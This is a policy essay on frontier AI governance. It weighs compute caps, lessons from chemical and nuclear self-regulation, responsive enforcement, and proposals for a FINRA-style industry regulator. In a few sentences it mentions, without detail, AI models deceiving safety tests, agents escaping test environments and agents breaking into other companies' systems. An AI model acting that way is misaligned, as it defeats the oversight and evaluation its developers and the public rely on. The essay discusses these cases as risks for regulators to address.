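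Today's compute thresholds rely heavily on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether reported figures are accurate or whether a company has disclosed every large training run.

A cap backed by chip monitoring would depend less on a company's good faith than any other instrument considered so far. Licence examiners start from the developer's own account of the dangers, courts need evidence from inside the company, and Anthropic can end its training delay at any time. Under the treaty, a chief executive who did not care about safety would still need thousands of chips, and inspectors would know where those chips were and how they were being used.

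Much of the trust still required would be placed in governments instead of companies. Each government would have to believe that the other had no secret data centre, even though the draft allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites such as military ones. The ban on research would also depend on people. The draft estimates that at most tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, and it would rely on interviews and protected whistleblowers to learn what they were doing. An engineer who found a much cheaper way to train a model, for example, would have to decide whether to report it.

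For models below the cap, the company's safety culture matters as much as before. Inspectors could pause a monitored training run that showed worrying abilities, but the treaty's training rules do not require a finished model to pass any test before release. If a safety team found odd results in a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the company's managers could still release it.

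## What chemicals and nuclear power show about self-policing and enforcement

Even under a cap on computing power, the safety of most models would depend on what their developers do without outside supervision. The AI industry is too young to have much of a record of self-policing. But American chemical makers and nuclear operators both began policing themselves after disasters, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

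### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

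The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for noncompliance.

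King and Lenox tested the programme using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

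Companies whose plants were dirtier than their competitors' were more likely to be members of the programme. From 1990, when the programme was under way, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a smoke screen. Once careful and careless companies were both members, outsiders found it harder to tell them apart, and the careless ones had less reason to improve.

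Joining did not necessarily make companies worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect on how a company did relative to its peers. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more thoroughly. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme brought no benefit than that it did harm.

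Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought even this conclusion was hard to draw from the data. Companies that joined the programme differed from those that did not, which could have biased the result in either direction. Few companies joined or left, so there were few cases in which the same company could be compared inside and outside the programme. Some of the production figures were also unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

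They dealt with the bias by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less to lose by joining Responsible Care, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. If plants that became members this way end up cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause. The method would fail if cleaner technology spread from one Dow plant to the other, so they also ran statistical tests of the assumption that it does not.

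Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no benefit for the average plant. In the final 2013 version of the study, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled about four years of progress. In an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, they mostly found no effect, though some versions of the calculation showed a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution per employee. The size of the estimated harm therefore depends a good deal on the sample and the method.

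### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. The same two economists studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

This result should count at least as much in the debate about AI as the one on pollution, because a model that escapes its test environment is more like an industrial accident than like routine emissions. The two results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, self-policing by AI developers should work best on dangers that would also hurt the developer, such as theft of a model's weights, and worst on harm to strangers, such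 as a customer's use of a model to design a pathogen.

The accidents in the data were also fairly common. If preventing three accidents per 100 plants was a 69 percent reduction, there would otherwise have been about four per 100 plants each year. A programme that prevents many small accidents might do little to prevent a rare disaster like Bhopal.

Responsible Care has changed since these studies. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005. The White House accord of September 2026 is somewhat stronger than the old Responsible Care because it calls for an outside auditor, but like the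 old programme, it has no penalties.

### What inspections and planning laws add

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when organisations keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

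Surveillance may have helped where threats did not because repeated inspections give a company a reason to keep its promise, whereas a company that signs to remove a threat has got what it wanted once it signs. Companies that volunteer without a threat may also simply have been more careful to begin with. In that case, withholding threats would not make a careless company sincere about its promise.

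On this evidence, it is a good sign that the signers of the White House accord made their promises without facing an explicit threat, but a bad sign that they face little surveillance under it. The finding on companies with poor compliance records also suggests that a promise is least useful for the developers whose habits most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

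Fourteen American states adopted process-based laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Each plant had to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants covered by these laws with the rest. Covered plants cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that state pollution-prevention programmes affected pollution, using differences in when states adopted them.

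These laws seem to have worked better than Responsible Care, although they left companies about as much freedom. They differed in that they applied to careful and careless plants alike, offered no badge for compliance, and allowed state officials to ask to see the plan.

Bennear's result is limited by its use of total weight, which is a crude measure. A plant could cut thousands of pounds of a mild chemical and keep releasing a few pounds of a very toxic one. Plants also report their own releases, so a law might change the reports more than the emissions. The result gives some support to process-based AI laws like California's SB 53, but nobody has a measure of catastrophic risk from AI comparable to the yearly release data Bennear used.

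### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission considered INPO as a model for oil companies. INPO was then inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

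INPO's inspection teams include people who work at other nuclear plants. They know what a well-run control room looks like and can recognise shortcuts they have been tempted to take themselves. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade. James Ellis, chief executive in 2010, listed the grades among the reasons INPO works, along with tough language, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates.

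INPO keeps the grades confidential, but other operators' chief executives learn about them. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility AEP, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and was less clear about two of its coal-fired ones. A safety report that might otherwise stop with a plant manager therefore reaches the chief executive, who controls the budget, in front of the peers whose opinion he probably values most.

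The operators also have a financial reason to speak up when they hear of trouble at each other's plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the federal regulator, points out that the Price-Anderson Act in effect makes them one another's insurers, so an accident at one plant costs all of them. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, the political scientist who wrote the first in-depth account of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Every chief executive at those meetings knew the NRC could step in, though INPO seldom needed it to.

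Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, who asked what financial regulators could learn from nuclear power, also credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. This evidence is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no non-members to compare with the members. American plants became safer after 1979, but they also had a federal regulator that had just been through Three Mile Island, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

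### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that ate into the metal. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole was four inches by five, and six inches deep. Only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick remained underneath, and according to the NRC it was never meant to provide structural strength. If the lining had failed, the reactor would have lost cooling water and had to rely on its emergency systems.

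An NRC inspection team found that signs of the corrosion had been there since at least 1998 and that the operator, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to notice them. The NRC had also made mistakes. It had let the plant delay the shutdown needed to inspect for cracks, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. In April 2002 the NRC announced that it rated Davis-Besse among the best-performing plants in the country. Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Rapid Regulator Response* that, on the same day, the NRC reported that the corrosion had compromised safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island.

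INPO did not prevent it either. If its teams came about every two years, they probably visited the plant at least once while the corrosion was growing. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded the regulator, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up the lessons available from other plants. The task force also found that the owner had failed to ensure that safety issues "would receive appropriate attention", which is very close to the definition of safety culture that the IAEA's advisers had written eleven years earlier.

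Two inspectors are much less useful if they miss the same problems. Suppose each misses a fifth of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same problem only 4 percent of the time. But if both rely on what the operator tells them, their mistakes will tend to overlap, and the figure could be close to 20 percent. An AI developer with an internal safety team, a hired auditor and a board committee could have the same weakness if all three read the same summary of the test results.

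The NRC then required the plant to stay shut, which INPO could not have done. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's senior managers accepted all but two. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems behind the failure. An external constraint did eventually repair a poor safety culture, but it took seven years, and the regulator recognised that the culture was poor only after a near miss.

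### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a general theory of how persuasion and punishment fit together. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks fines, then criminal penalties, and at the top suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company reforms, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

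The reasoning is that companies have mixed motives. Some managers want to do the right thing, others calculate whether complying is in their interest, and the same person may do either on different days. A regulator that punishes every lapse will teach well-meaning managers to hide their mistakes and call their lawyers, while calculating managers will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that starts gently and escalates can treat companies according to how they behave. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with a severe penalty in reserve can rely more on persuasion, because companies know that refusing will bring harsher measures.

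Safety culture and hard constraints need each other. A constraint protects careful companies from being undercut by careless ones. It also helps cautious people inside a company, since a head of safety who can say "we will lose our licence" has a better chance of delaying a launch than one who can only say she is worried. A good culture gives the regulator information it could not get otherwise, such as an odd test result that an engineer reports and no inspector would have found. It also covers dangers that the law's drafters never thought of, and it lets a small inspectorate focus on the companies that cause most of the trouble.

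The evidence fits this account fairly well. Responsible Care had meetings, shared norms and peer pressure but no penalties or outside checks, and its members did not become cleaner than other companies. INPO had similar meetings and peer pressure but was backed by a regulator, and most people who have studied it think it worked. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed what effective programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and they have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. Still, two industries are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

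For the theory to work, the regulator has to notice violations, or it won't know when to escalate. It needs penalties at every level, because a regulator whose only penalty is closing a company will rarely dare to use it. It also has to remember a company's past conduct and be independent enough to punish one whose staff it meets every month. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that such regular contact could lead to capture, so they proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a right to take part.

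Whether escalating penalties deter violations depends heavily on how often the regulator detects them, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer saves $38 million each time it skips a week of safety tests before a launch. The regulator issues a warning the first time it catches the company, a $1 million fine the second time, and a ban on release that costs the company $1 billion each time after that. A company that cares only about money will ignore the warning and the fine. If the regulator catches a fraction q of violations, the company will skip the tests an average of 2/q times before it reaches the stage where being caught again would bring a ban. It will then stop only if q × $1 billion is more than $38 million, or q is above 3.8 percent.

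| Chance of catching each violation | Expected violations before the company faces a ban | Time this takes with four launches a year | Does the threat of a ban stop the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 year | Yes |
| 10% | 20 | 5 years | Yes |
| 3% | 67 | 17 years | No |

Responsive regulation starts with persuasion and escalates if that fails, which is a weakness where a single failure could be catastrophic. A regulator of river pollution can let a company off with a warning because the next violation will probably be no worse than the last. An AI regulator might not get the chance to escalate. For the few gravest risks, it should therefore start with strong measures, such as refusing permission to release a model until the company has finished the required tests, and keep persuasion for everything else. The nuclear industry works roughly like this, with INPO conducting friendly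 peer reviews at plants that needed a licence to open.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power had. In 2010, 26 utilities ran American reactors, few enough for their heads to meet in one room, and only six companies signed the White House accord. AI developers also have expertise that governments struggle to match. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* gives the same reason for supplementing strong government regulation of the nuclear and oil industries with self-policing. An engineer from Anthropic who spent a month inspecting Google's safety tests would probably notice things that an official would miss.

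It is less clear that AI developers share one reputation. The public and the courts sometimes treat them as a group, and the nonprofits that sued in San Francisco in November named five developers at once. A catastrophe caused by one would surely bring strict laws for all. But short of a catastrophe, a developer can gain from a rival's failure. If OpenAI's agents break into another company's systems, some of OpenAI's business customers may move to Anthropic or Google, whereas a household in Ohio could not switch reactors after Davis-Besse.

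A shared reputation has drawbacks as well as benefits. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies shared a public image, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think without changing what its members do. Fishermen who share a lake cannot restore its fish by changing public opinion. AI developers are closer to the chemical companies, because until a serious accident happens, a convincing safety report helps a developer's image as much as a safe model does.

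Competition is the largest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic competition among nuclear operators. An operator that told others about a faulty valve therefore lost little. An AI developer that explains how its model deceived a safety test may reveal how it trained the model, and one that delays a launch by six weeks gives up much of its lead. Peer reviewers like INPO's would see the secrets that developers most want to keep from each other. Developers could still share some things with fairly little loss, such as how an agent got out of its test environment, because the lesson is useful to everyone and reveals little about how to build a better model.

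Nuclear technology also changed slowly, so inspectors who had spent twenty years with the same kinds of reactor could agree on good practice and grade a plant against it. Even so, they missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, a type of damage the industry had seen twice in 1987. AI inspectors would have to grade safeguards for models that are at most a few months old. They could grade things that change more slowly, such as how quickly bad news reaches the chief executive, but a good grade for management would not show that the model was safe.

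The United States also lacks a regulator with strong powers to back up self-policing in AI. No developer needs a federal licence, and the White House accord relies on persuasion alone, which is only the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. California's SB 53 adds a small penalty, a fine of up to $1 million, but nothing stronger. The European Union comes closest to the escalating enforcement that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Its AI Office began with a voluntary code, went on to formal requests for information, and can impose fines or order a recall. Whether companies believe it will use its stronger powers will depend on what it does with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some American proposals would instead give an industry-run body legal powers of its own.

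Governments could require every AI developer to report serious incidents to a public register, using the same definitions, without waiting for any of this. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions to a public register, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI has no equivalent, and California keeps its incident reports confidential. With a public register, researchers could compare companies that signed the accord with those that did not, and could probably see within a few years whether the signers had fewer serious incidents.

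## An industry-run regulator with legal powers

An industry can also police itself under a law that makes its rules binding. American stockbrokers have done this for decades through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them and can ban them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, officials in the Trump administration and several outside experts proposed something similar for frontier AI.

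### How brokers regulate each other

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how FINRA operates under the SEC. To change a rule, FINRA publishes a proposal, the public comments, and the SEC decides, often within a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC can reverse it within 60 days. FINRA can fine a firm that breaks a rule, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

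FINRA is a hard external constraint on any single brokerage firm, mainly because the firm must belong to it to trade securities. A broker that FINRA bars has to stop trading. The chemical makers' association that ran Responsible Care could also expel a member, but the company could have gone on making chemicals.

The need for government approval also keeps the rules in place when members no longer want them. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause as soon as the pledge seemed too burdensome, but brokers who want a weaker rule have to persuade the SEC. If FINRA fails to act against a firm, the SEC can take the firm to court itself.

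The AI industry already has a body that could develop into something like FINRA. The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among its members, which by April 2026 included every major developer except xAI. But membership is voluntary, the forum has no legal authority, and no government agency oversees it. If it recommended a month of outside testing before each launch, a member could ignore the advice. The nuclear industry's peer inspectors had no legal powers either, but a federal regulator backed them.

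### What the company heads proposed

By July 2026 the heads of the three leading developers had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. They had commercial reasons to want a predictable process. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before release, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the interventions excessive.

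Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) matched each plan to an existing institution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a FINRA for AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June, OpenAI had published a separate blueprint for American law that gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers.

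| Plan | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What is compulsory | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails may not enter the US market | Nothing at first; later, passing the tests | Not mentioned |
| Altman, July | An American-led international forum would analyse capabilities and risks | The forum would offer access to the technology to those who follow its rules | Following the rules, as the price of access | Dealt with in OpenAI's blueprint |
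| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, plus private assessors and auditors | Only the developer | CAISI's evaluation once it is ready, yearly audits, published frameworks, incident reports | Congress overrides those that cover the same risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer, then an independent evaluator | A federal agency, possibly only through a court | Testing, independent evaluation, twice-yearly risk reports, security | They stand unless federal law is at least as strong, and any override is narrow |

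Only Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an industry-funded regulator. Developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States. Hassabis does not specify who would make that judgment, and developers would help design the early tests. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Google had published a similar scheme, "FARO", in June.

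Altman's plan would enforce rules by controlling access to AI rather than by imposing direct penalties. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal to make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This would give the forum influence over a country that wants American models, but much less over a company that builds its own.

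OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make federal testing compulsory but leave the decision to launch with the developer. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty, much as a drug company could under the 1938 law. Khan, who annotated the blueprint clause by clause, concludes that the test would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with them. She also warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

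Anthropic (2026) goes further. Its framework offers legislators several options and allows them to begin with a lighter approach, whereas Axios reported that Amodei wanted an agency with the power to block models from the first day. Under the main option, the agency could act only if the developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own opinion of a model's danger.

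These details matter if a safety team gets odd test results a week before a launch. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company could publish the results and launch anyway. It could also launch under the first stage of Hassabis's plan. Under Anthropic's framework, unexplained results would probably not count as a finding of significant risk, but if the evaluator said it needed another month to investigate them, the lack of time could be grounds for stopping the release. This power is useful because an evaluator can know that its work is unfinished long before it can prove that a model is dangerous.

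### Board seats, money and staff

Two proposals from outside the companies address what Hassabis leaves open. Thomas, a Harvard law student, wrote the first for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He would have Congress create a supervising agency, require every large developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, and give the forum power to write and enforce rules. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the second, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026). The three, who include former chief AI specialists at the National Security Agency and NIST, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but trust the industry less.

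Thomas would give every member company a seat on the board and add independent directors approved by the agency. He expects perhaps a dozen members. If independent directors had to form a majority, as they must at FINRA, the board would need at least 13 independents, for a total of 25. The companies could then pass any measure they all supported by persuading one independent director. If the companies instead shared four seats on a board of 13, they would need three of the nine independents.

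Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. But they do not think board seats are enough, because independent directors can acquire new conflicts of interest over time. They would therefore divide the work:

- No money from AI companies would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested".
- Companies would pay for shared testing tools, which every evaluator could use.
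- Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. The examples they give are RAND, for its experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its work on civil rights.

They fear a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, before which companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. Thomas prefers to fund the whole body through industry fees, because fees would let it pay market salaries without waiting for Congress to approve the money.

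Industry funding is riskier in AI than in finance because an AI body would have few members. FINRA collects its $1.3 billion budget from an industry of more than 3,000 firms, so a typical firm cannot threaten it by withholding a fee. If six developers each paid $50 million a year to an AI body, it would lose a sixth of its income if one left. Compulsory fees would remove the threat, but membership of Hassabis's body would be voluntary at first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that tie each company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw the money or the access. Anthropic suggests that companies pay into a common fund and that, in high-stakes cases, highly rated evaluators be assigned to them at random.

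Thomas would borrow safety researchers from the companies to help write the audit rules. These researchers would know which tests a developer can game, but an engineer on loan from Google would be writing rules that Google must later obey. Nguyen and colleagues would let company engineers build the testing tools but make evaluation a separate profession, with scholarships, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest. This division seems better, although training enough people would take years. Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a developer's processes and its continuing monitoring, because a test of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next.

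### Binding competitors together

The best argument for compulsory membership is that no company would lose customers by being more careful than its rivals. If a new model adds $2 billion a year to a developer's sales, as assumed earlier, a 30-day review costs about $160 million. A developer that waits alone may also lose customers to a rival that does not. If every developer has to wait 30 days, a company that was six weeks ahead keeps that lead.

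Thomas argues that competition forced Anthropic to abandon its pledge to pause. Anthropic's later six-week delay suggests this claim is too strong. But a common rule would make longer delays much easier to bear, and it would bind companies that would never delay voluntarily.

An industry-run regulator would do less about competition from abroad. Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country, including open-weight models. A Chinese company that failed the tests might lose American business customers, but it could still publish its model and improve it at home. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive American systems. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, attributed it to America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Making Google wait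 as well would do little to reassure a developer that fears losing to China.

### Rules that suit every member

Compulsory membership stops one company from undercutting the others, but it does not help if they all want a weak rule. FINRA's predecessor ran the Nasdaq market in 1994, when economists reported that dealers in many of its leading stocks were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The practice kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

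AI developers also share interests that the public may not. All of them use unreleased models internally, for example, so they might agree on strict tests before release and leave internal use almost unregulated. Experts on regulatory capture have warned about this kind of influence over the agenda. An industry-run body would formalise that influence but also make it easier to see. Thomas points out that the companies already lobby privately, whereas the forum would have to publish its proposals and answer comments.

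Axios also reports a worry that start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with a process designed around the largest companies. Thomas replies that a company able to spend billions of dollars on a model can afford to comply. That is a fair answer on cost, but open-source developers could still be unable to do what the rules require. For example, a rule that a developer must be able to switch off every copy of its model would cost OpenAI little, but would in effect ban publishing the weights. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board, which might help them stop such a rule or at least make the other members defend it.

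FINRA's fast track for minor changes could also be dangerous in AI. A developer could release a model under a weakened test during the sixty days the agency has to reverse the change, and nobody can recall published weights. A simple remedy would be to let stricter tests take effect at once but require approval before any test is relaxed.

Critics of the whole approach think these repairs don't address the main problem. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026) notes a conservative complaint that FINRA is opaque and unaccountable, but still considers it a plausible model for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is so slow.

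### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. If six developers privately agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers could sue, and a court might treat the agreement as a safety measure or as a cartel. Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, which carries this risk. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks the government for "legal certainty" so that developers can share information about threats, incidents and testing methods, which suggests that the companies take the antitrust risk seriously even for much milder cooperation.

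FINRA largely avoids the problem because Congress wrote the system into law and put the SEC above it. Thomas would do the same for AI. The supervising agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give private bodies. An executive order would be a much weaker basis, because the president could use one to set up a voluntary forum but probably could not compel a company to join or exempt its agreements from antitrust law.

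### Since September 2026

As of early December, no developer had to answer to an industry-run regulator. The Trump administration made the closest attempt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and in July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Officials later circulated a draft executive order for such a body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stopped. Trump instead signed the White House accord. Neither the accord nor its December deadlines provide for compulsory membership, penalties or government approval of the companies' standards.

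OpenAI has moved towards stricter rules than those in its June blueprint. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 September that the company wanted compulsory testing, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". In June OpenAI opposed letting CAISI block a release, so this would be a significant change if the gates blocked the release of models that failed. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Unlike FINRA's members, developers would not write the rules under that bill.

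Many campaigners and Democrats want the government to do more of the work itself. In a 16 September letter, ARI and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and to let states add stricter ones. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that Cantwell had released principles that would involve the government in testing. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) objects that the White House would control a government regulator. He prefers independent standard-setters and auditors.

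If Trump and the new Democratic Congress cannot agree on federal testing, an industry-run body might return as a compromise. Thomas said in April that people who want to protect innovation need safety advocates' support to override state laws, and safety advocates need a bill that the industry will not block. Trump already likes the idea of companies policing themselves, so the harder negotiation would probably be over how much power to give the agency overseeing them.
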